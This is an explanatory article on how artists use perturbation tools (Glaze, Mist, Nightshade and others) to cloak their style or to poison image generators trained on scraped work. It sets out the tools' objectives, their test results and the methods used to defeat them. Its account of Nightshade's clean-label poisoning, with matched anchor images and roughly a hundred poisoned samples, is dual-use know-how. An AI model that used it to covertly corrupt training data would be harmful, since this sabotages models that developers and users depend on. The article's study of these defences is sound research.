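# Protest data poisoning by artists and creators against generative AI models

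## How models learn from scraped work, and what artists could do about it before 2023

Protest data poisoning, or protest poisoning for short, means altering creative work, or planting false material online, so that AI models trained on it without permission work worse. Artists, musicians, writers and website owners have done this since 2023 as protest, as a deterrent or in self-defence. The first tools were for pictures. They were a response to text-to-image models, which turn a written description (a prompt) into a picture and in 2022 became good enough to imitate working illustrators. Stable Diffusion mattered most to those illustrators, because the company Stability AI released it openly that August, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could run it and train it further.

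### From web page to base model

A text-to-image model learns from pictures paired with text about them. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) described in *LAION-5B* how they built the public dataset from which Stable Diffusion's developers drew. They started with Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived the web since 2008 using a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically and copies their content. A recent snapshot covered about 3 billion pages. From the code of those pages, the team collected pictures that had alt-text, the short description a web author adds for screen readers or for when a picture fails to load. They dropped tiny files and very short texts, then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture and a text match, to remove poor matches. This reduced some 50 billion pictures to 5.85 billion pairs. None of these filters removed copyrighted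 work. The team recommended the dataset for academic research only, though the paper lists Stable Diffusion, by then a public model, among the things people had built with it.

A picture 512 pixels square holds 786,432 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Most of them record detail that nobody notices, and training directly on them is slow. To avoid this, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) puts an encoder in front of the model. It turns the picture into a much smaller block of numbers, called its features, and a matching decoder can turn features back into a picture. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the block has an eighth of the picture's height and width and four numbers at each position, so a picture 512 pixels square becomes 16,384 numbers, forty-eight times fewer. Every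 possible block is a point in what researchers call feature space. The model treats two pictures as similar when their points are close together, whether or not they look alike to a person.

The part that does the drawing is the denoiser. During training the software adds random noise to a picture's features, and the denoiser has to work out what noise went in. Its training objective, in the notation of Rombach and colleagues, is to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

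‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε is the noise that the software added, z_t the noisy features at noise level t, y the caption, and τ the text encoder that turns the caption into numbers. The term ε_θ(…) is the denoiser's estimate of the noise, and training adjusts the denoiser's internal settings θ to bring that estimate closer to ε. The caption makes the noise easier to estimate, so training links words to features. If an artist's name appears in enough captions, the model links it to the artist's style, and a prompt can then use the name to call up that style. To produce a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, the denoiser removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt, and the decoder turns the result into pixels.

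The first public version was trained for 431,000 steps, with 2,048 pairs in each, on 256 high-end processors. The model such a run produces, before anyone adapts it, is called a base model. An individual illustrator's portfolio makes up a tiny fraction of its training data.

### Twenty pictures and two dollars

Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) note in *Glaze* that models could produce paintings in the style of Greg Rutkowski, a famous Polish artist, because the training data held many of his paintings labelled with his name. Less famous artists were hard to imitate until people learned to fine-tune models, which means training a base model further on a small set of examples.

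Google researchers presented the best-known method for teaching an image model a new subject in *DreamBooth* (2022). According to the survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), the user trains the model on three to five pictures of the subject, paired with a prompt that contains a unique identifier and an ordinary class word such as "dog". The model learns to associate the identifier with whatever the pictures have in common, which can be a style as easily as a subject. Google did not release its code because it feared misuse. Eleven days after the announcement, an Amazon engineer published a version for Stable Diffusion, according to Baio's *Invasive Diffusion* (2022). Shan and colleagues reported that training a model on an artist's style can take as few as twenty pictures and about eighteen minutes on an old consumer graphics card. They used the term "style mimicry" for making a model produce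 new pictures in a particular artist's style without the artist's consent.

In the autumn of 2022, Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, learned from an email that a Reddit user had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations. He had released the result for anyone to use, with her name as the keyword for producing the style. Baio spoke to both of them. The user, Ogbogu Kalu, was a Nigerian engineering student in Canada who wanted to make comics and had not known Mengert's work before he helped another user with it. The training took two and a half hours on a rented processor and cost him less than two dollars.

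Mengert said that she would have refused if Kalu had asked. She could not have given permission for all the pictures anyway, because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned some of them. She also did not think the imitation was good. She said it captured her brush textures and some of her colours but missed the expressions and characters that people hire her for, yet it carried her name. Kalu thought the training was legal and the technology inevitable, but he acknowledged that this case "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". He renamed the model and added a note that Mengert had nothing to do with it. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 pictures by the comic artist James Daly III.

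Other artists rated this kind of imitation higher than Mengert did. Shan and colleagues showed mimicry of 23 artists to 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists, and 77% judged it successful or very successful. The survey circulated among artists already active on the issue, so respondents were probably more worried than artists in general. Still, a poor copy under an artist's name harms the artist, as does a good copy that takes their commissions.

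### Protest, withdrawal and robots.txt

ArtStation is a portfolio site for game and film artists, owned by Epic Games. Users of image generators often added "trending on Artstation" to their prompts, which steered the model towards the popular ArtStation pictures in its training data, according to The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* (2022). In December 2022 AI images began to appear on the site's front page, and artists protested. Vice's *Artists Are Revolting Against AI Art on ArtStation* (2022) traced the protest to the costume designer Imogen Chayes, who posted a red "no" sign over the letters AI, drawn by Alexander Nanitchkov. The illustrator Nicholas Kole saw it slipping down the page, reposted it and invited others to join in. Within a week users had uploaded it thousands of times, according to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting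 Back Against A.I. Image Generators* (2022).

Some protesters wanted ArtStation to ban AI images, while others would have accepted labels. ArtStation refused the ban and offered tags that let artists allow or disallow training on their work. The Verge's *ArtStation is hiding images protesting AI art on the platform* (2022) reported that the site also removed protest images from its homepage, citing "site usability". Ars Technica's *Artists stage mass protest against AI-generated artwork on ArtStation* (2022) pointed out that the protest images could have no immediate effect on existing models, since Stable Diffusion had learned from ArtStation's images long before.

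Artists could also stop showing their work. Suzanne Helmigh, an art director at a games company, told her followers that she was thinking of taking hers down, and in the survey by Shan and colleagues, about half of those who posted art online expected to cut back or had already done so. DeviantArt introduced its own image generator on 11 November 2022 and by default counted its users' pictures as training data. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared digital artists on the site with makers of physical crafts, whom the generator threatened less, and found that the digital artists published 21% fewer works afterwards. But most freelance illustrators find clients through online samples, so hiding their work costs them income.

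Anyone who ran a website could also use robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of the site in which the owner lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should stay out of. Two lines are enough to ask a given crawler to stay out of the whole site. Some crawlers read the file first and comply, but compliance is voluntary. Registries in which artists could opt out of training had the same weakness. An illustrator who posted on ArtStation had no control over ArtStation's robots.txt, and the file has no effect on pictures that a crawler has already copied.

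### Small changes in pixels, large changes in features

Another approach leaves the picture online but changes what a model can learn from it. It adds a perturbation, a small, calculated change that people barely notice but that greatly alters the features a model extracts from the picture.

Simple arithmetic explains much of how faint changes to a picture can greatly alter the features an encoder computes from it. For very small changes, a feature behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the picture's colour values, of which there might be 786,432. If every value shifts by a step or two out of 255 in a random direction, most of the shifts cancel out. If software chooses each direction so that every shift pushes the feature the same way, they all add up. With weights of equal size, the chosen shifts move the feature about 887 times as far as random ones typically would (the square root of 786,432),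 though both look equally faint. The software needs an encoder to calculate these directions. If the trainer uses a different encoder, the perturbation has to work on that one too, which researchers call transfer and which is never certain.

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by changing its training data. The attacker may also attach false labels, but clean-label poisoning keeps the labels accurate and alters only the content. This suits someone who posts their own picture under their own name and wants it to look normal to human viewers.

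How much change will people put up with? Counting the difference pixel by pixel is a bad guide, since a blur that anyone would notice changes each pixel only slightly. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed a better measure, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which the later tools for artists use as well. It runs both versions of a picture through a neural network trained for some other visual task and compares their features layer by layer:

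d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − ŷ₀ₗ)‖²

The ŷ terms are the two pictures' features at layer l, scaled to a common length. H and W are that layer's height and width, and the inner sum runs over all positions in the layer. The weights w are fitted to human judgements. Identical pictures score zero. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements, most of them about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Distances in the networks' features, even before fitting, matched people's judgements 67% to 69% of the time, compared with about 63% for older measures. This is a real improvement, but the patches were only 64 pixels wide and people spent about three seconds on each, so a low score doesn't guarantee that an illustrator will find a change acceptable in a finished piece.

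### Faces first

The first people to use perturbations this way wanted to hide from face recognition. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, were reacting to Clearview AI, a company that had collected more than 3 billion online photos to identify strangers. Their tool, from the University of Chicago, adds what they called a cloak to each photo before its owner posts it. It picks a photo of a very different person as a target and searches for the change δ that solves

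minimise Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x ⊕ δ)), with |δ| < ρ

where x is the owner's photo, x_T the target's, Φ the encoder, ⊕ the act of applying the cloak, and ρ the limit on visible change. A recognition model trained on the cloaked photos learns the wrong features for that person, and when a street camera supplies an ordinary photo, the model matches it to somebody else. Shan and colleagues reported protection of 95% or more, and 100% against services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++.

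A harder test did not reproduce those figures. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) objected in *LowKey* that the commercial tests had used a gallery of only 50 pictures. With a far larger gallery, Amazon's service recognised 93.7% of unprotected photos and 77.5% of those whose owners used Fawkes. Their own tool, LowKey, reduced the rate to 0.6%. It calculates its changes against four encoders at once, with and without blur, so that they transfer better to other models, and it uses LPIPS to keep them faint.

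Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, tried to make pictures useless for training. A model learns by correcting its errors, so they searched for faint noise that makes the error on a picture close to zero from the start, leaving the model little to correct. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, a common network's accuracy fell from about 95% to 20%, where random guessing would give 10%. However, they had added noise to every picture in the training set, which no artist could arrange. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) showed that adversarial training, in which the trainer deliberately perturbs the pictures during learning, breaks the protection, and proposed a more robust noise.

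### Who moves first

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that more robust noise would not solve the problem, because people must alter their pictures before posting them and cannot change the copies that scrapers collect. The trainer can then wait for a method that defeats the alterations.

"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" describes this as a game in rounds. In each round, people post new pictures, perhaps with improved perturbations, and the trainer may use anything collected so far. Suppose the trainer finds a method that resists all the perturbations used through round five. It can train on the pictures from those rounds and ignore later ones, because a face changes little in ten years, so improving the perturbations in round six doesn't help. This is not an arms race in the usual sense, because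 a perturbation has to defeat every method developed later, and the trainer needs only one that works on old pictures.

Experiments by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues supported their argument about timing. Fawkes, from July 2020, failed against a face recognition model published the following March. LowKey fooled that model but failed against a version of CLIP that the team had fine-tuned on faces. A trainer unwilling to wait for a newer model could run the public tools on a set of celebrity photos and train a model to treat cloaked and clean versions alike. Before this training, the model misidentified 55% to 77% of the protected users' photos; afterwards it did no worse on them than on anyone else's. Updating Fawkes did not solve the problem either. Version 1.0 fooled one model every time when it had cloaked all of a person's photos, but the error rate was 6% if the original version had cloaked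 half of them. The team acknowledged that the tests used tidy datasets and one protected person at a time, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on the exact figures. They also worried that such tools could do harm by persuading cautious people to post photos they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and they put their hopes in legislation.

Much of this applies to art. An illustrator cannot cloak a picture again after someone has scraped it, and by 2022 many had years of unprotected work online. But artists are better placed in two respects. A mimic needs at least a handful of clean pictures, and preferably twenty, whereas a single clean photo could undo a person's protection against face recognition. Artists also gain more from delay, because an imitator held off for five years misses five years of commissions, while a face match still exposes the person even if it comes five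 years late. In 2023, the Chicago group behind Fawkes released Glaze, which cloaks an artist's style.

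## Glaze and the cloaking of an artist's style, from 2023

Professional artists approached the Chicago group in September 2022, and its researchers began joining online meetings with hundreds of them. Several artists helped with the project, including Karla Ortiz, the lead plaintiff in a class action against AI art companies. They advised the group on how much change to their pictures they would tolerate, and passed its surveys on to colleagues. The group's existing cloaking tool, Fawkes, worked poorly on art.

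### Why face cloaks fail on art

A face recognition encoder only has to tell people apart, so its features mostly describe identity. The encoder in an image generator must keep enough information for the decoder to rebuild the whole picture, including the objects, their positions, the colours and the brushwork. Shifting these richer features by the same distance requires more visible changes to the image.

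Fawkes also changes features that are unrelated to an artist's style. It shifts a picture's features towards those of another picture, and two paintings by different artists rarely show the same scene. If the original is a portrait and the target is a harbour, much of the cloak goes into making the sitter look like boats. This doesn't help the artist, who doesn't mind if a model can draw a seated woman as long as it can't imitate their style.

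Shan and colleagues tested this by giving Fawkes an image generator's encoder and the same limit on visible change as Glaze. Artists rated Fawkes's protection successful 41.0% of the time, compared with more than 93% for Glaze. LowKey and PhotoGuard did worse than Fawkes. PhotoGuard pushes a picture's features towards zero to stop people from editing it with AI.

The obvious remedy is to change only the features that carry style, but nobody knows which features those are. Style has no mathematical definition, and it may depend mostly on colour in an impressionist painting and on shape in a cubist one. Shan and colleagues therefore used an example instead of a definition. If software can copy a painting and change only its style, the difference between the two images' features approximately represents the style.

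### One portrait, three steps

Suppose a painter wants to post a realist portrait of a woman. Glaze first chooses a target style. It averages the features of the painter's pictures and does the same for a few pictures in each candidate style. The 2023 tests used 1,119 candidates from searches such as "Impressionism painting by Monet" in WikiArt, a large collection of digitised art. Glaze ranks the candidates by their distance from the painter's average and picks one at random between the 50th and 75th percentiles, say Van Gogh. A nearby style would be little use because most people wouldn't notice if a model drifted from impressionism to Fauvism. The painter should keep the same target for every picture, so that all the cloaks shift a model in the same direction.

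The second step is style transfer, which repaints a picture in another style while keeping its content. Stable Diffusion can do this when given the portrait and a prompt that names the target style. The result shows the same woman in the same pose, in Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes. The software uses this copy only as a guide, and the painter never posts it.

In the third step, Glaze searches for the cloak δ that solves

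minimise ‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − p, 0)

x is the original portrait, x + δ is the cloaked version that the painter will post, T is the target style and Ω(x, T) is the Van Gogh copy. Φ is the encoder, so the first term is the squared distance between the features of the copy and those of the cloaked portrait. The second term penalizes visible change. LPIPS estimates how different the cloaked portrait looks from the original, p is the budget for that difference, and α sets the weight of any excess over p. With the usual budget of 0.05, a cloak that scores 0.03 adds nothing to the total, while one that scores 0.07 adds 0.02α.

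The software calculates which way to shift each colour value to bring the two sets of features closer, shifts them all slightly, and repeats this 500 times. The penalty applies once the visible change exceeds the budget, so the search favours changes that move the features a long way with little visible effect. Because the woman and her pose are the same in both pictures, the software uses almost all of the budget to change the style. The process took 1.2 minutes per picture on a powerful graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

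Visitors to the painter's website see a realist portrait. A mimic downloads it along with other cloaked pictures by the same painter, has a captioning model describe each one, adds the painter's name to the captions and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on the captioned pictures. The captions are still correct because the cloak hardly changes the content. But the cloak has shifted the pictures' features part of the way towards Van Gogh's style, so the model links the painter's name to a blend of the two styles. A prompt for a castle by this painter then produces one in that blend.

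Even a partial shift can be enough. An image generator's output varies continuously, so any shift in the features shows up somewhere in the picture. Stray Van Gogh brushstrokes in a realist portrait may be enough to make it useless to the mimic. A face recognition system, by contrast, outputs a single name, so a cloak that only lowers its confidence may not change the result.

### What artists counted as success

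For the 2023 evaluation, four working artists lent the Glaze team between 26 and 34 private pieces each, none of which appeared in the public training datasets that the team checked. The team added 195 historical artists from WikiArt, with 30 pieces each. It fine-tuned two base models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL-E-mega (an open-source model based on OpenAI's first DALL-E), on 80% of an artist's pictures, then used captions from the remaining 20% as prompts. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) noted in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that the fine-tuning code the Glaze team sent them used Stable Diffusion 1.5 rather than 2.1.

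The team surveyed 1,156 artists, and 151 of them also took part in a longer follow-up. For each attempt at mimicry, participants saw four imitations beside four originals and rated Glaze's protection on a five-point scale. The success rate is the share of participants who chose "successful" or "very successful", so it measures artists' opinions rather than the share of imitations that failed.

With Stable Diffusion, the rate was 94.3% for the working artists and 93.3% for the historical ones. It was under 5% for imitations from models trained on uncloaked pictures. As a check, the team used CLIP to sort the imitations into 40 genres. For about 96% of the imitations from models trained on cloaked art, the artist's own genre was not among CLIP's top three results.

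The raters knew they were judging a protection tool, and more than 88% said they would like to use it, so goodwill probably raised the scores somewhat. But goodwill can't explain a jump from under 5% to over 93%. The scores are also harder to interpret because an imitation could fail by being in the wrong style or simply by being bad. DALL-E-mega's images were so poor that artists rated protection successful about 30% of the time even when there was no cloak.

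Artists also had to accept the changes a cloak made to their work. The team showed each participant three pairs of original and cloaked pictures, and more than 92% were willing to post the cloaked versions at a perturbation budget of 0.05. Nearly a third would have accepted a budget of 0.2, where the marks are plainly visible. One wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection", and over 80% already put watermarks on their pictures or posted them at low resolution. But quadrupling the budget raised the success rate only from 93.3% to 96.1%.

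### Harder cases and attempts to get round it

A mimic may use a different encoder from the one Glaze used to calculate the cloak. When the team tested Glaze against encoders with other designs and training data, its success rate stayed above 90%. The rate was above 92% against Scenario.gg, a commercial service that trains a model on pictures a customer uploads and doesn't reveal its method.

Most artists already have uncloaked work online. When only a quarter of the mimic's training pictures were cloaked, 87.2% of raters still called the protection successful. An established artist might need some time to reach even that proportion. Just over 40% of artists with work online expected their portfolios to grow by more than a quarter each year, so a year of cloaking would cover a little over 20% of their work.

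The team then played the mimic and tried to defeat its own tool:

- Adding random noise to the cloaked pictures, or compressing them heavily as JPEG files, left the success rate above 87%.
- Repairing the damage afterwards, with software that removes noise or sharpens a picture while enlarging it, brought the rate down to 85.3% at the lowest.
- Training the encoder to give cloaked and clean pictures the same features, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had done against Fawkes, left it above 88%.
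- Software that looked for cloaked pictures so that the mimic could discard them found barely half of them, and more than a third of those it flagged were clean.

Some of these results are weaker evidence for the cloak than they seem. A model trained on noisy pictures learns to draw noisy pictures, and artists counted those as failed imitations. Retraining the encoder weakened the cloak's effect but also made the model's pictures worse. A mimic with a better method of cleaning the pictures would have avoided that problem. In 2024, Hönig and colleagues overturned the 2023 figures with little more than standard image-processing tools.

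The team released Glaze as a free program in March 2023. According to Thacker (2023), in *Glaze protects artists’ images from ‘unethical AI models’*, the first painting published with a cloak was Ortiz's *Musa Victoriosa*. Within three months, several groups had tried to defeat the tool. One group used PEZ, a method that takes a single picture and finds a prompt that reproduces its style. Another smoothed the pixels repeatedly to remove the cloak. The team tested both methods and found neither recovered the artist's style.

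### Attacking the encoder or the denoiser

Glaze works on the encoder, while other researchers targeted the denoiser. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presented AdvDM in February 2023, a month before Glaze came out. Training normally adjusts the denoiser to reduce its error in estimating the noise. AdvDM keeps the denoiser fixed and adjusts the picture to make that error as large as possible. It needs no target style, since it aims only to make the model treat the picture as unlike its training images.

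That May, Liang and Wu's *Mist* (2023) combined this with an attack on the encoder. The encoder attack moves the picture's features towards those of a fixed target image, by default a dense, high-contrast pattern of the word "MIST". Mist uses both attacks by default, but users can choose either one alone. This may be why later papers classify Mist differently. Hönig and colleagues tested the encoder attack and treat Mist as an encoder protection, while *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it as an attack on the denoiser that leaves more visible marks than Glaze does.

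Which attack works better depends on how the mimic trains. Liang and Wu compared two training methods on Van Gogh's paintings. DreamBooth retrains the denoiser, whereas textual inversion leaves the model unchanged and learns a new "word" for the style. The scores below are for precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble the originals, so a lower score means better protection. In the "cropped" columns, the mimic trimmed the edges of the protected pictures and resized them before training.

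| Protection | Textual inversion | Textual inversion, cropped | DreamBooth | DreamBooth, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Encoder attack | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Denoiser attack | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Both (default) | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

Attacking the denoiser worked best against textual inversion, which leaves the denoiser unchanged, and it still worked after cropping. DreamBooth changes the denoiser during training, and the same attack was useless against it once the mimic had cropped the pictures. The encoder attack remained more effective because people who fine-tune a model normally don't change its encoder. The default was a compromise that did not always work well. These were small tests on a single famous painter, with 50 generated pictures for each trained model.

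Liang and Wu also reported that Mist still worked after cropping, but Glaze did not. The Glaze team says on its website that cropping, screenshots and compression don't break its cloaks. Van Gogh's work is a poor test of whether the cloaks survive, because Stable Diffusion had already learned his style before any fine-tuning.

An attack on the denoiser can account for how fine-tuning will change it. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) aims to stop people from making fake pictures of someone from a few photos. Its software fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean photos of the person and calculates the perturbation that most increases the copy's error. It then trains a stand-in for the mimic's model on the perturbed photos and repeats the process starting from that stand-in. The final perturbation is therefore fitted to a denoiser much like the one the mimic will have.

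In their main test of Anti-DreamBooth, Le and colleagues gave the mimic four photos of each person. Face detection software found no face in 7% of the generated pictures when all four photos were clean, and in 63% when all four carried the perturbation. The rate fell to 29% when two of the four were clean and to 8% when three were, almost the same as with no protection. Le and colleagues also tried steering the model towards a chosen target, as Glaze does, but for the standard prompt this barely raised the rate compared with no protection. They had decided against Glaze's own method because its style-transferred copies are hard to adapt to faces. They tested Anti-DreamBooth only on photos of people, but Hönig and colleagues later found that it also hinders style mimicry when the mimic takes no countermeasures.

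### Newer designs

More recent tools target smaller parts of the model. *StyleProtect* (Tang, Krinsky and Bharati, 2025) targets some of the cross-attention layers, the parts of the denoiser where the words of a prompt influence the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has sixteen of them. Tang and colleagues ran prompts such as "a dog in the style of Claude Monet", measured how strongly each layer responded to the artist's name and to the object, and picked the four layers whose responses were weighted most towards style. StyleProtect fine-tunes only those four while it adjusts the perturbation against them, which takes about 39 seconds per picture.

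StyleProtect protected paintings only slightly. On a scale where 1 means identical style, imitations of 30 well-known artists scored 0.28 without protection and 0.23 with StyleProtect. They scored 0.36 with Glaze, higher than with no protection, which suggests that the measure is unreliable for artists whom the model already knows. StyleProtect did better on five cartoon styles, where the score fell from 0.44 to 0.25. Its marks were more visible than Glaze's, with an LPIPS score of 0.26 against 0.06. Tang and colleagues tested StyleProtect only against Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was by then three years old, and used automatic scores instead of artists' judgements.

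Other tools are designed to withstand purification, the processing of a protected picture to remove the perturbation while keeping the content. *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), reports that StyleGuard and AntiPure both account for purification when calculating their perturbations. The survey also covers protections against face recognition and AI editing, and it found that researchers still test most of them mainly against opponents who make little or no effort to adapt.

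### The limits the team states, and why it keeps the code closed

The Glaze team acknowledges that the tool leaves visible marks, especially on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, which have no texture to hide them. Version 2.0 reduced the problem but did not solve it. The remaining marks affect cartoonists and anime artists more than oil painters.

On its website, the Glaze team calls the tool "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry" and cites the argument about timing by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. The team hopes to protect artists while laws and regulations catch up.

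The program is free, runs on the artist's own computer and sends no pictures back to the Chicago team. The team has not released the source code because it wants "to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", meaning attempts to defeat a protection by someone who knows how it works. Secrecy probably achieves only part of this modest aim. The 2023 paper sets out the algorithm, and anyone can run the program on their own pictures to collect matching pairs of clean and cloaked versions, which a mimic needs to train a model to ignore cloaks. Closed code also makes outside checks harder. Hönig and colleagues could rerun Mist and Anti-DreamBooth from their public code, but had to test Glaze through its Windows program without seeing its code.

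The team also warns that Glaze has little or no effect on styles that base models already know, such as impressionism, Van Gogh or the look of the anime-style game *Genshin Impact*. Glaze still had a 93.3% success rate for historical artists because the mimic in those tests always fine-tuned a model on cloaked pictures. Nobody needs to do that to imitate Van Gogh, since a base model prompted with his name will draw on what it already learned from uncloaked pictures. Living artists whose names already work as prompts, such as Greg Rutkowski, have the same problem.

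## Nightshade and the poisoning of base models, 2023 to 2024

Glaze can spoil a model that a mimic fine-tunes on a few dozen pictures. A base model learns from hundreds of millions of pictures or more, so an illustrator who cloaks forty of them has no noticeable effect on it. Researchers assumed that the size of the training set also made base models safe from poisoning. In earlier work on other kinds of models, an attacker typically had to supply close to 20% of the training data. For LAION-5B, 20% would be more than a billion image-text pairs, and even 0.1% would be nearly six million.

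Shan, Ding and colleagues, from the Chicago group that made Glaze, challenged this belief in *Nightshade* (October 2023). They worked out how much poison it takes to make a model draw one thing wrongly, such as dogs, rather than to damage everything it can draw. In their tests, about 100 poisoned pictures were enough.

### How few pictures show a dragon

The team counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a part of LAION-5B that developers often use to train image models. The word "dragon" appeared in 0.049% of the captions, and including captions with related words raised the share only to 0.104%. A few words are very common and most are rare, a pattern the team called concept sparsity.

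Sparsity helps an attacker because training on a picture captioned "a harbour at dawn" has little effect on what a model produces for "dragon". Someone who wants to corrupt "dragon" therefore competes only with the relevant pictures, roughly a thousand in each million. But sparsity is a proportion, so a dataset a thousand times larger contains about a thousand times as many dragon pictures, and the attacker has to compete with all of them.

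The team first tried the crudest method, adding pictures of cats with captions about dogs. It took 500 to 1,000 of these mislabelled pairs to corrupt a concept. In SDXL, a larger 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, the effect was not apparent at 500 pairs but was clear at 1,000.

This number was already far below a million, but mislabelled image-caption pairs are easy to find. Software that scores how well a picture fits its caption, as CLIP did for LAION-5B, detected 89% of them. The method is also useless to an illustrator who wants to post a painting of a dog with an accurate caption.

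### A dog with the features of a cat

Nightshade changes a picture's features but keeps its accurate caption. To make the word "dog" produce cats, for example, an attacker would alter the features of dog pictures that are still captioned as dogs. Nightshade is also designed to give each sample as much influence as possible, so that an attack needs fewer of them.

The attacker starts with ordinary dog pictures and their captions. A caption such as "my dog with two children on a beach in Wales" spreads the sample's influence over several words, so the software uses a text encoder to measure how close each caption is to the word "dog" and keeps the 5,000 closest. It picks the captions for the poison at random from these, so that a developer can't find them by repeating the selection.

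Next the attacker needs target pictures of cats, which the team calls anchor images. Photos of cats from the web vary widely. If one sample pulled "dog" towards a close-up of a kitten and another towards a black cat behind a curtain, their effects would partly cancel out, as random changes to pixels do. So the attacker uses an image generator to make the anchors from a plain prompt, "a photo of a cat", which gives typical cats that resemble one another.

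The software then matches each dog picture with an anchor and searches for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(a)), with LPIPS(x + δ, x) < p

where x is the dog picture, a the anchor, Φ the encoder and p the limit on visible change. The team set p at 0.07, somewhat looser than the usual 0.05 in Glaze.

A person who looks at the result sees a dog, matching the caption. But the denoiser receives the word "dog" together with something close to the features of a cat, and training links the two. TechSpot's *Nightshade, a free tool to poison AI data scraping* relayed the team's example for the public, an image of a cow in a green field whose features resemble those of a large leather purse lying in the grass. The method also works on styles, so a prompt for "fantasy art" might produce something like impressionism.

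Nightshade's search resembles Glaze's, but Glaze aims at a copy of the same painting in another style and keeps the subject unchanged. Such cloaks are of little use against a base model. Shan's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, reports that Glaze and Mist barely improved on plain mislabelling against base models, since both assume that most of the training images are cloaked.

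The Nightshade program that the team released in January 2024 gives artists less control than the attacker in the paper had. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* tells them to describe each picture with a single word, the "poison tag". The program suggests a tag, and the artist corrects it if necessary. A picture of a girl in a forest should get only "girl", though a picture of Supergirl should get "supergirl". The artist should then put the tag in the alt-text, a caption or somewhere else near the picture. The effect is strongest when every poisoned picture of a car shifts towards the same thing, such as a cow.

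An illustrator starts from one finished piece and can't pick the best of thousands of captions. On many sites, the illustrator also doesn't control all the text that a crawler finds beside the picture. Artists' samples are therefore probably weaker than those in the paper.

### What a hundred samples did

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade in two situations. In one, they trained a small model from scratch on 1 million captioned pictures. In the other, they took three existing models (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd) and trained them further on 100,000 new captioned pictures with the poison mixed in, as a company might when it updates a model. The paper's appendix lists 50,000 clean captioned pictures.

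The team asked each poisoned model for pictures of the concept and had CLIP classify them. The success rate is the share that CLIP classified as something else. For one concept in SDXL, the success rate was 85% with 100 poison samples and 96% with 200. Human reviewers found that many of the pictures CLIP had classified as the concept were also poor, including one of a dog with six legs. After 50 poison samples, they considered only 20% of such pictures usable.

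Longer or stranger prompts didn't avoid the effects of the poison. The team tested about 300 prompt variations for each concept, such as a dog in the Amazon rainforest, a dog from behind, a blue dog and a dog in the style of Van Gogh. With 200 poisoned samples, the attack's success rate stayed at 89% or above.

An artist doesn't know which model will train on a picture, so the team also made poison with one model and tested it on another. With 200 samples, the success rate was between 72% and 90%. Poison made with SDXL transferred best, reaching at least 85% on each of the other three models. This is encouraging for artists, though all four models came from the same few years and use broadly similar methods.

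The effect also lasted. Shan describes a version of Stable Diffusion 2 that the team poisoned with 500 samples and then trained on 200,000 further clean pairs, after which the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. These pairs were random, however, so few of them would have shown the poisoned concept, and this concept sparsity again favoured the attack.

Another group later got Nightshade to work on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a paper about a different attack, used Nightshade for comparison when fine-tuning that model and SDXL. It measured how often a prompt produced an association that the attacker had planted, such as strawberries whenever someone asked for fruit. The rates for Nightshade ranged from 44% to 91% on SDXL and from 52% to 94% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 27% or less on the clean models. The method therefore doesn't depend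 on the Chicago group's own set-up, but these tests used fine-tuning, in which poisoned images compete with far less clean data than in the training of a base model.

### Where the figure of 100 comes from

The figure that made Nightshade famous, 100 poisoned samples, comes from small training runs. Those samples made up 0.1% of the data in runs on 100,000 image-text pairs and 0.2% in runs on 50,000. Developers train leading base models on far more data.

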